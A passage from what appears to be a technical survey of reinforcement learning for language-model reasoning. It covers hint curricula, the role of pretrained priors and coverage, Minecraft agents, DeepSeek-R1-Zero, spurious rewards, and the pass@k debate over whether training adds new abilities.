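They then trained on 128 of these problems and compared three ways to choose the hint length. The simplest mixes five hint lengths throughout training. AdaBack, an earlier method, searches for a useful length for each problem separately and gives longer hints again after a failure. Zhu and Han's own method sets a limit on hint length for each problem and never raises it. It draws a random length up to that limit and, if at least half the attempts succeed, makes that length the new limit. With AdaBack, the share of practice without any hint stopped rising at about 40%, a plateau that Zhu and Han designed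 their method to avoid.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, average of nine tests | Qwen3-0.6B, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3% | 31.3% |
| 128 unsolved problems, shuffled hint lengths | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| 128 unsolved problems, AdaBack | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| 128 unsolved problems, hints only get shorter | 47.3% | 34.0% |

All the trained models took the same number of training steps, so using 16 times fewer problems didn't reduce computing by the same factor. The method also needed 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 problems to find the unsolved ones, and a teacher that could solve them.

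Liu and colleagues do without a teacher by telling the model the final answer and asking it to explain how to get there. They keep an explanation only if the model can recover the answer from it, and then remove its steps one by one, starting from the last. On the training problems, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 84.6% to 89.1%, and of a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for reasoning from 68.2% to 89.9%. Llama3.1-8B's score fell by 0.4 points and DeepSeek-Math-7B's by 1.1, perhaps because their explanations were less useful, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

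The same idea works to some extent in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden parts of a text instead of writing from left to right. *CanvasAnneal* (2026) starts training with part of a teacher's solution visible and hides more of it over time. This helped early learning on a tool-use task and an arithmetic puzzle, but helped less on MATH. The models generally also needed some attempts from scratch.

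### Boundary-aware Curriculum RL

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) select problems by difficulty and add a small number of teacher solutions. They first sample 256 answers to each of about 1,950 training problems and sort the problems into five bands: Easy, Medium, Hard, Frontier and Beyond. Frontier problems are difficult but have at least one correct answer among the samples, while Beyond problems have none. A model that fails 256 independent attempts probably has a success rate below about 1.2%, so a Beyond problem isn't necessarily impossible for it.

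A teacher model then writes full solutions to a few Frontier and Beyond problems, including a check halfway through and a second approach. The learner trains on these solutions, then does reinforcement learning on the hardest range of problems that still gives enough reward. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with each of five models, using between 20 and 43 teacher solutions in each round.

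They measured pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaged over the three tests, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Boundary-aware curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
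| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Average | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

The curriculum raised the average by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum also reduced the number of unsolved test problems across the five models from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 problems they had failed before, so they must also have failed about 38 they could previously solve.

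Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the two tests make up two thirds of the average. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it reported a score of 86% on AIME 2024, yet here the same model solved only 16.7% of the problems even with 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could explain this. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

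The main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the ordering, because the curriculum group also received the teacher's solutions and the ordinary group didn't. Differences among the five models give only a few clues. Qwen3-8B practised on the same range of difficulty, Medium to Beyond, in all three rounds and had the smallest lead over ordinary RLVR, 2.8 points, which might mean that changing the range helps. Llama had the fewest teacher solutions, 60, and the largest lead, 22 points, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the number of solutions. But 15 of those 22 points are there because ordinary RLVR lowered Llama's score.

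Zhu and Han's experiment separates the effect of hints from the effect of their order more cleanly, because every schedule used the same problems and the same teacher. Shuffled hints raised the larger model's score by 8.4 points and the smaller model's by 7.7, compared with 10.5 and 11.1 under the best schedule. Qu and colleagues also got their results with a hint of fixed length for each problem. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from giving the model a way to succeed at all, and the order of practice added less.

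## What the learner must know before training

Hints help because they let a model succeed at problems it would otherwise always fail. A good prior can do the same without changing the problem, whether it comes from the network's architecture, demonstrations or pretraining.

The architecture determines which patterns a network learns easily. AlphaGo Zero's layers treated every part of the board alike, so a pattern learned in one corner carried over to the others. This speeds up learning, but the first moves are still no better than random. Demonstrations improve the first moves because they pair situations with the actions that a competent player chose. AlphaStar, for example, imitated 971,000 human games. Pretraining uses much broader data that wasn't collected for the task, such as web text. Pretraining and demonstrations overlap, since web text contains many worked solutions.

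### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 choices, each with four options, only one of which is right, and the reward comes at the end. A random policy succeeds on average once in $4^{20}$ (about 1.1 trillion) attempts. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds about once in eight attempts ($0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$).

| Chance of getting each choice right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Groups of 8 attempts with a success |
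|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 137 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 131,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 65% |
| 95% | 1 in 3 | 97% |

At a million attempts per second, the random policy would need about 13 days for its first success. Even a mediocre prior can change this. Raising the chance of making each choice correctly from 50% to 70% makes success more than 800 times as likely, and reward can then improve the policy further.

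The example is harsher than most real tasks because it has only one correct path and no way to recover from a mistake. A mathematics problem can usually be solved in several ways, and a model can notice an error and go back. But a written solution may run to thousands of tokens, with far more than four options for each.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this kind of arithmetic into a theorem about language models. They compare the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the policy $\pi^\star$ that training aims for. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$:

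$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of answers that must be drawn from the base model to get a good one, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. If the target policy always makes all 20 choices correctly, the coefficient is 1.1 trillion for the random policy and 8.2 for the policy that gets each choice right 90% of the time. If the base model can never produce the answer, the coefficient is infinite.

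The theorem applies to any algorithm that doesn't score a large share of all possible answers. Given enough parameters, such an algorithm may have to generate a number of answers that is at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The second term appears because a strong penalty keeps the target policy close to the base model. With a maximum reward of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 limits the ratio to about 22,000, while a $\beta$ of 0.05 allows 485 million.

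The proof uses one prompt with a single hidden answer that earns a high reward and that the base model almost never writes. To find this answer, an algorithm must either keep sampling from the base model until it appears or try different policies until one happens to favour it. The number of policies it must try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The theorem sets a minimum on how many answers an algorithm must generate, but no comparably severe minimum on how many it must score. Foster and colleagues describe a method, SpannerSampling, that generates many answers but sends a pair for scoring only if the two differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered. The number of scored answers then doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient. This would help more when scoring requires a laboratory experiment than in mathematics, where a verifier checks an answer in a moment and generating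 the answer takes most of the computing.

A learner can sometimes avoid much of this work by exploring one step at a time. In the example with 20 choices, the ratio is 1.1 trillion for the whole sequence but only 4 for each choice. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can exploit the smaller ratio if it can return to a partial answer and try different continuations, and if the target policy has a suitable mathematical form. Their algorithm learns the last step first and works backwards, much like a reverse curriculum.

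These results are for a worst-case hidden answer in a simplified model, equivalent to a network in which training changes only the last layer. In practice, success on one problem can make success on another more likely, as it did when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed medium-sized star graphs with large ones.

### Minecraft with human video

In the video game Minecraft, a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. To get diamonds, the player must gather wood, craft tools, mine iron, smelt it and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

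*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an OpenAI agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. With these controls, even an agent already facing a tree must attack it 60 times in a row to get a log. A random policy that attacked half the time would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

Many people post videos of themselves playing Minecraft, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Researchers therefore paid contractors to play while software logged their actions. From 1,962 hours of this play, a network learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and got 90.6% of key presses right. Inferring an action this way is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and another network learned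 to imitate the labelled play.

Imitation alone produced a weak player. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and a limit of ten minutes per game. The result depended heavily on the starting policy:

| Start of reinforcement learning | Result |
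|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of online video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Further imitation of videos about the early game | Diamonds in almost 20% of games, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

Human players with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%. The agent in the second row had seen people use furnaces in its training videos. Baker and colleagues think it failed because its chance of smelting iron was too low even when it had the materials, so there were no successful attempts to reinforce.

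The last row shows how easily an agent can lose its prior. While the agent practised chopping wood, it seems to have forgotten later skills that hadn't yet earned any reward. A KL penalty towards the imitated policy, like the one used in AlphaStar, preserved those skills until they became useful.

### Minecraft without human video

A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds from random weights, without watching anyone play. All ten of its training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. But at the end of those steps, the agent obtained one in only 0.4% of games, even though each game could last 30 minutes.

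Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a world model while it plays, but it uses the model to train its policy rather than to search before each move. The policy is trained on imagined sequences about 15 steps long, and a value network estimates the reward beyond them.

The researchers replaced the human videos partly by making the game easier to control. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the agent could craft an item with a single action, whereas VPT had to drag objects around a menu. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a policy that picks actions at random is unlikely to hold a button for hundreds of steps. This removed much of the obstacle that had stopped VPT's untrained agent at its first log. The agent also received its health and an exact count of its possessions as numbers.

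DreamerV3 earned +1 for each of 12 items leading up to the diamond, so the rewards guided it along a path that people had chosen. This guidance can't explain why DreamerV3 succeeded where VPT's untrained agent failed, because VPT rewarded a similar list of items.

Hafner and colleagues ran three other algorithms in the same modified game, also from random weights. DreamerV3 scored 9.1 on average and the others 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, where collecting every item scores about 12. None of the other three found a diamond, but with simpler controls, even ordinary algorithms got far beyond the first log. The games and algorithms differ too much from VPT's for an exact comparison, but the simpler controls appear to have provided a large part of the benefit that VPT got from its human prior. DreamerV3's lead over the other three is then due to its learning method.

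A world model helps when reward is rare because it learns from every frame. An agent that receives no reward can still learn that trees give wood and that lava is dangerous. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. DreamerV3 therefore learned during training some of what VPT had learned from video beforehand.

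The next version, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and its policy first imitated people, then practised inside the model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

For language models, pretraining supplies most of the prior. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. It earned one reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and another for placing its reasoning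 and answer between the right markers.

Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

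DeepSeek calls this pure reinforcement learning, which fairly describes everything after pretraining. But the base model could already write readable mathematics and working code, and it solved 15.6% of these competition problems. If it had the same chance on every training question, about 93% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer. The real success rates varied from question to question, but the model clearly had plenty of correct answers to learn from.

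Some of R1-Zero's faults came from pretraining as well. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's multilingual training. The model must also have reconsidered its reasoning in some answers before reward could strengthen that habit. The base model need not have done so often, because the policy changed a great deal during training.

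To make the final R1 model's output easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, so the released model also learned from demonstrations. DeepSeek published the models' weights but not the base model's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how much worked reasoning that data contained.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

Two base models of similar size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama.

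Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. In Countdown, a model might check its result, find that it has reached 23 instead of the target 24, and try another approach. Qwen already showed these behaviors before reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely did.

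This difference could have been a coincidence, since the two models also differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore *primed* Llama with a small amount of training on examples that contained the habits. Reinforcement learning then improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked roughly as well as examples with correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. This is good evidence that the missing habits had held Llama back, and that the examples did more than give away solutions.

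Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a cause of self-improvement through reinforcement learning. Their experiment supports this for Countdown, a game that rewards trying many combinations. They point out that other tasks may depend on other habits, and mention reasoning by analogy as one to study.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a base model already has useful behaviours, training might bring them out even when the reward is meaningless. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first demonstrating this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They found that Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate on mathematics tests after training with rewards that were random or favoured wrong answers. Other model families, including Llama, didn't benefit in the same way.

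This is surprising because GRPO's updates should cancel out on average if a coin toss decides each reward, since an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one. However, GRPO's clip blocks some updates but not others, which can leave a net effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's *entropy*, meaning the variety of its outputs. If the method a model uses most often is also its best one, making its answers less varied could raise its score without teaching it any mathematics.

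Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with three kinds of false reward: a coin toss, a reward of 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones, and a reward for matching a common wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorised, only accurate rewards improved performance consistently. This makes the original gains look much more like recall of familiar problems.

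*Spurious Rewards Paradox* claims to have located the network layers where false rewards switch the model from reasoning to memory. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model's answer could change for other reasons, so this part of the evidence assumes some of what it is meant to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that contamination doesn't affect its results, because its training datasets aren't on the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument depends on the list being complete, and it addresses only the training problems. A model could still have memorised the test problems.

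Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward. Repeating the training with a random reward, or on another family of models, is a useful check. Many of the experiments on curricula also used Qwen models. Their main comparisons are safer than a before-and-after score, since each tested one training method against another on the same base model.

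### Small models with known pretraining data

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by pretraining their own models. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on a general mathematics corpus mixed with different proportions of question-and-answer data. The datasets presented solutions in different styles, so the researchers could see that reinforcement learning strengthened one style and nearly eliminated the others.

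To see why this happens, suppose a model writes 30% of its solutions as code and 40% of those succeed. It writes the other 70% as prose, and 20% of those succeed. The KL-penalty formula from the work on Diplomacy weights each style's original share by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is here the style's success rate. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the ratio of code to prose becomes $\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{4} \approx 23$, so the model would write code about 96% of the time. A moderate advantage in success rate is enough to make one style take over, and the model may lose the ability to solve problems that the other style handled better.

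Reinforcement learning changed more than the style of the model's answers. Training on GSM8K's easy word problems also improved results on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. These gains could come from new skills or from more reliable use of old ones. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University added a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and reinforcement learning. During mid-training, the model still learns to predict text, but the text is closer to the tasks it will later practise for reward. The researchers used artificial reasoning problems, which let them control what the model saw at each stage.

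One experiment tested whether a model could apply familiar reasoning in a setting that had been rare in pretraining. For example, a model might have learned to add and subtract in many stories about shops but only a few about zoos. Reinforcement learning could extend the skill to the rare setting only if pretraining had included enough examples from that setting, though a small number sufficed. This fits the theory of coverage, in which a good answer takes more samples to find the less probable it is, and can't be found at all if its probability is zero.

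With total compute held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. A developer with a weak base model may therefore do better to spend part of the compute budget on improving the prior before running rollouts. The best share probably depends on the model, and a study of artificial problems can't determine it for the much larger models that companies release.

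## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The score alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers give the model hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training, and check whether any attempt succeeds.

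### Pass@k and coverage

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is average accuracy. *Coverage* is the set of problems a model can solve at least occasionally within a stated sampling budget.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other.

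| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is 45 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can solve only one of the two problems. The base model overtakes it at about 69 attempts. The trained model is therefore better for a user who wants one answer, and the base model is better for someone who has a verifier and can make 256 attempts.

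Sampling exactly $k$ answers once would give a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

The definition has to include a sampling budget, because the claim that a model "could already do" something is informative only for a practical number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could likewise have played any legal game of Go by chance.

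### Where base models catch up

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they took Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a version that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem in six test sets.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six tests when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The results were similar in programming and visual reasoning.

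To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
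| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the problems the model had trained on, by a net 58 out of 2,000. Most of the loss came late in training, however. In a comparison of six algorithms that included GRPO after 150 steps, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model.

The trained models could mostly solve only problems that the base models could solve too. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, another trained model could solve one problem that its base model couldn't, but could no longer solve four that its base model could.

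Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model would find the trained model's solutions likely. They used *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The more predictable a model finds a text, the lower the text's perplexity, down to 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning.

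This evidence is weaker than it looks because perplexity averages over all tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual step that the base model gives a 1 in 1,000 probability, that step raises the perplexity by only 0.7%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would rarely take the step that makes it work.

*Distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation adds new reasoning patterns while current RLVR doesn't. But distillation also gives the model far more information, since a teacher's solution contains thousands of tokens and a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer.

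The argument that RLVR only selects existing abilities therefore needs four premises:

- A problem is within a model's ability if the model solves it at least once in a practical number of attempts.
- If reinforcement learning added abilities, the trained model would solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts.
- Trained models solve few such problems.
- The training runs in these experiments are a fair sample of what reinforcement learning can do.

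### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k therefore overstates base models' ability. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to it) are correct.

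"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" compares Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO team. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, because reading them all by hand would have taken too long. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer. Even at 1,024 attempts, it stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already solve most problems soundly within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

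The result depends on the judge's accuracy. Over 1,024 attempts, even rare mistaken approvals add up. Wen and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting results where every judgement had to be favourable. The judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have failed some sound but terse solutions.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for luck. They read the correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems it had solved, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but luck can't explain why the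 curves also cross in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by chance. Luck probably does inflate base models' scores on the AIME.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Let $p_c$ be the share of a model's answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

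$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30% of the answers have sound reasoning, $\alpha$ is 90% and $\beta$ is 10%, the averages are about +1.18 and −0.51, so the update favours sound reasoning.

A flawed solution with a correct answer still gets a positive advantage. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. The theorem covers only the training problems. It explains how existing sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model would find reasoning that it never samples.

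### Problems gained and problems lost

Average pass@k can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. Wu and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved at least once before and after training. For most models, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 to each of the other problems. Two of the models were versions of ProRL, which NVIDIA researchers had trained for an unusually long time.

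| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only, 256 attempts | 761 | 83 | 104 |

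Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a run of 1,000 attempts will include a success only 63% of the time. Two such runs of the same model would give different results nearly half the time. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

ProRL also had limited room to improve on the mathematics problems. Its base model already solved 91% of them with 8,192 attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved five of the remaining 136.

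These counts treat a problem that a model solves once in 2,000 attempts the same as one it always solves. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but coverage at 2,048 attempts doesn't show this improvement because the base model also solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

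Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways to test whether the training method was responsible for lost coverage, meaning fewer problems solved within 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written solutions, maintained or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the fine-tuned model 66.9%.

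This shows that neither the base model nor the choice of problems made the loss inevitable. It doesn't show how much of the loss DAPO's algorithm caused, because fine-tuning also used written solutions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole training recipes and would need to change one component at a time to find the cause.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tried to show that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues report that its developers suspected those experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration began. ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

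ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its training included Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic verifiers. When Wu and colleagues retested the resulting model, it kept its lead on three kinds of these puzzles up to the largest number of attempts they tried.

Wu and colleagues also found that answer formats skewed the comparison between the two models on Reasoning Gym. The base model often gave a usable answer in a format that the verifier rejected, such as a fraction in different notation, while ProRL had learned the expected format during training. They clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before counting gains, so their results better reflect how much reasoning improved.

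*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. The model first exploits what it already does well, which can narrow its coverage. With prolonged training, it explores and can expand its coverage. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order when they trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70% to 73% partway through training, a gain of one problem, then fell to 67% by step 300. On the larger Olympiad set, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Coverage might have recovered in a longer run, but both versions of ProRL also lost more problems than they gained.

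Wen and colleagues note that most research on RLVR uses models of at most 32 billion parameters because training is expensive. These results may therefore not hold for the largest models.

### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Standard mathematics tests are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because the base model may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called DELTA to avoid this. One part adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 video game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions couldn't have been in the pretraining data.

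On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote no fully correct program in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. If these attempts were independent, 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. Starting from that partly trained model, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, which they call *grokking*. The model eventually solved all the test problems.

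The number of attempts helps explain the long plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an average step would include about 0.8 successes, enough for reward to begin reinforcing a strategy. The first model succeeded too rarely for this to happen.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability that the starting model lacked for practical purposes. But the training needed partial credit from tests that people had designed, and the model could already write programs and follow instructions for an unfamiliar language.

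Sun and colleagues tested whether trained skills carry over to new problems, using another part of DELTA that involves programs simulating bouncing balls. Models improved on harder versions of familiar tasks and on some combinations of tasks they had practised separately, such as a rotating ball inside a rotating box. They did much worse when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever.

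### Combining skills

A model may be able to do two tasks separately but not in sequence. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that transform strings of characters to argue that language models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Suppose $g$ doubles every letter and $f$ reverses the string. Applying $g$ to "cat" gives "ccaatt", and applying $f$ to the result gives "ttaacc". A model that can apply $f$ and $g$ separately still has to keep the intermediate string and use it as the next input.

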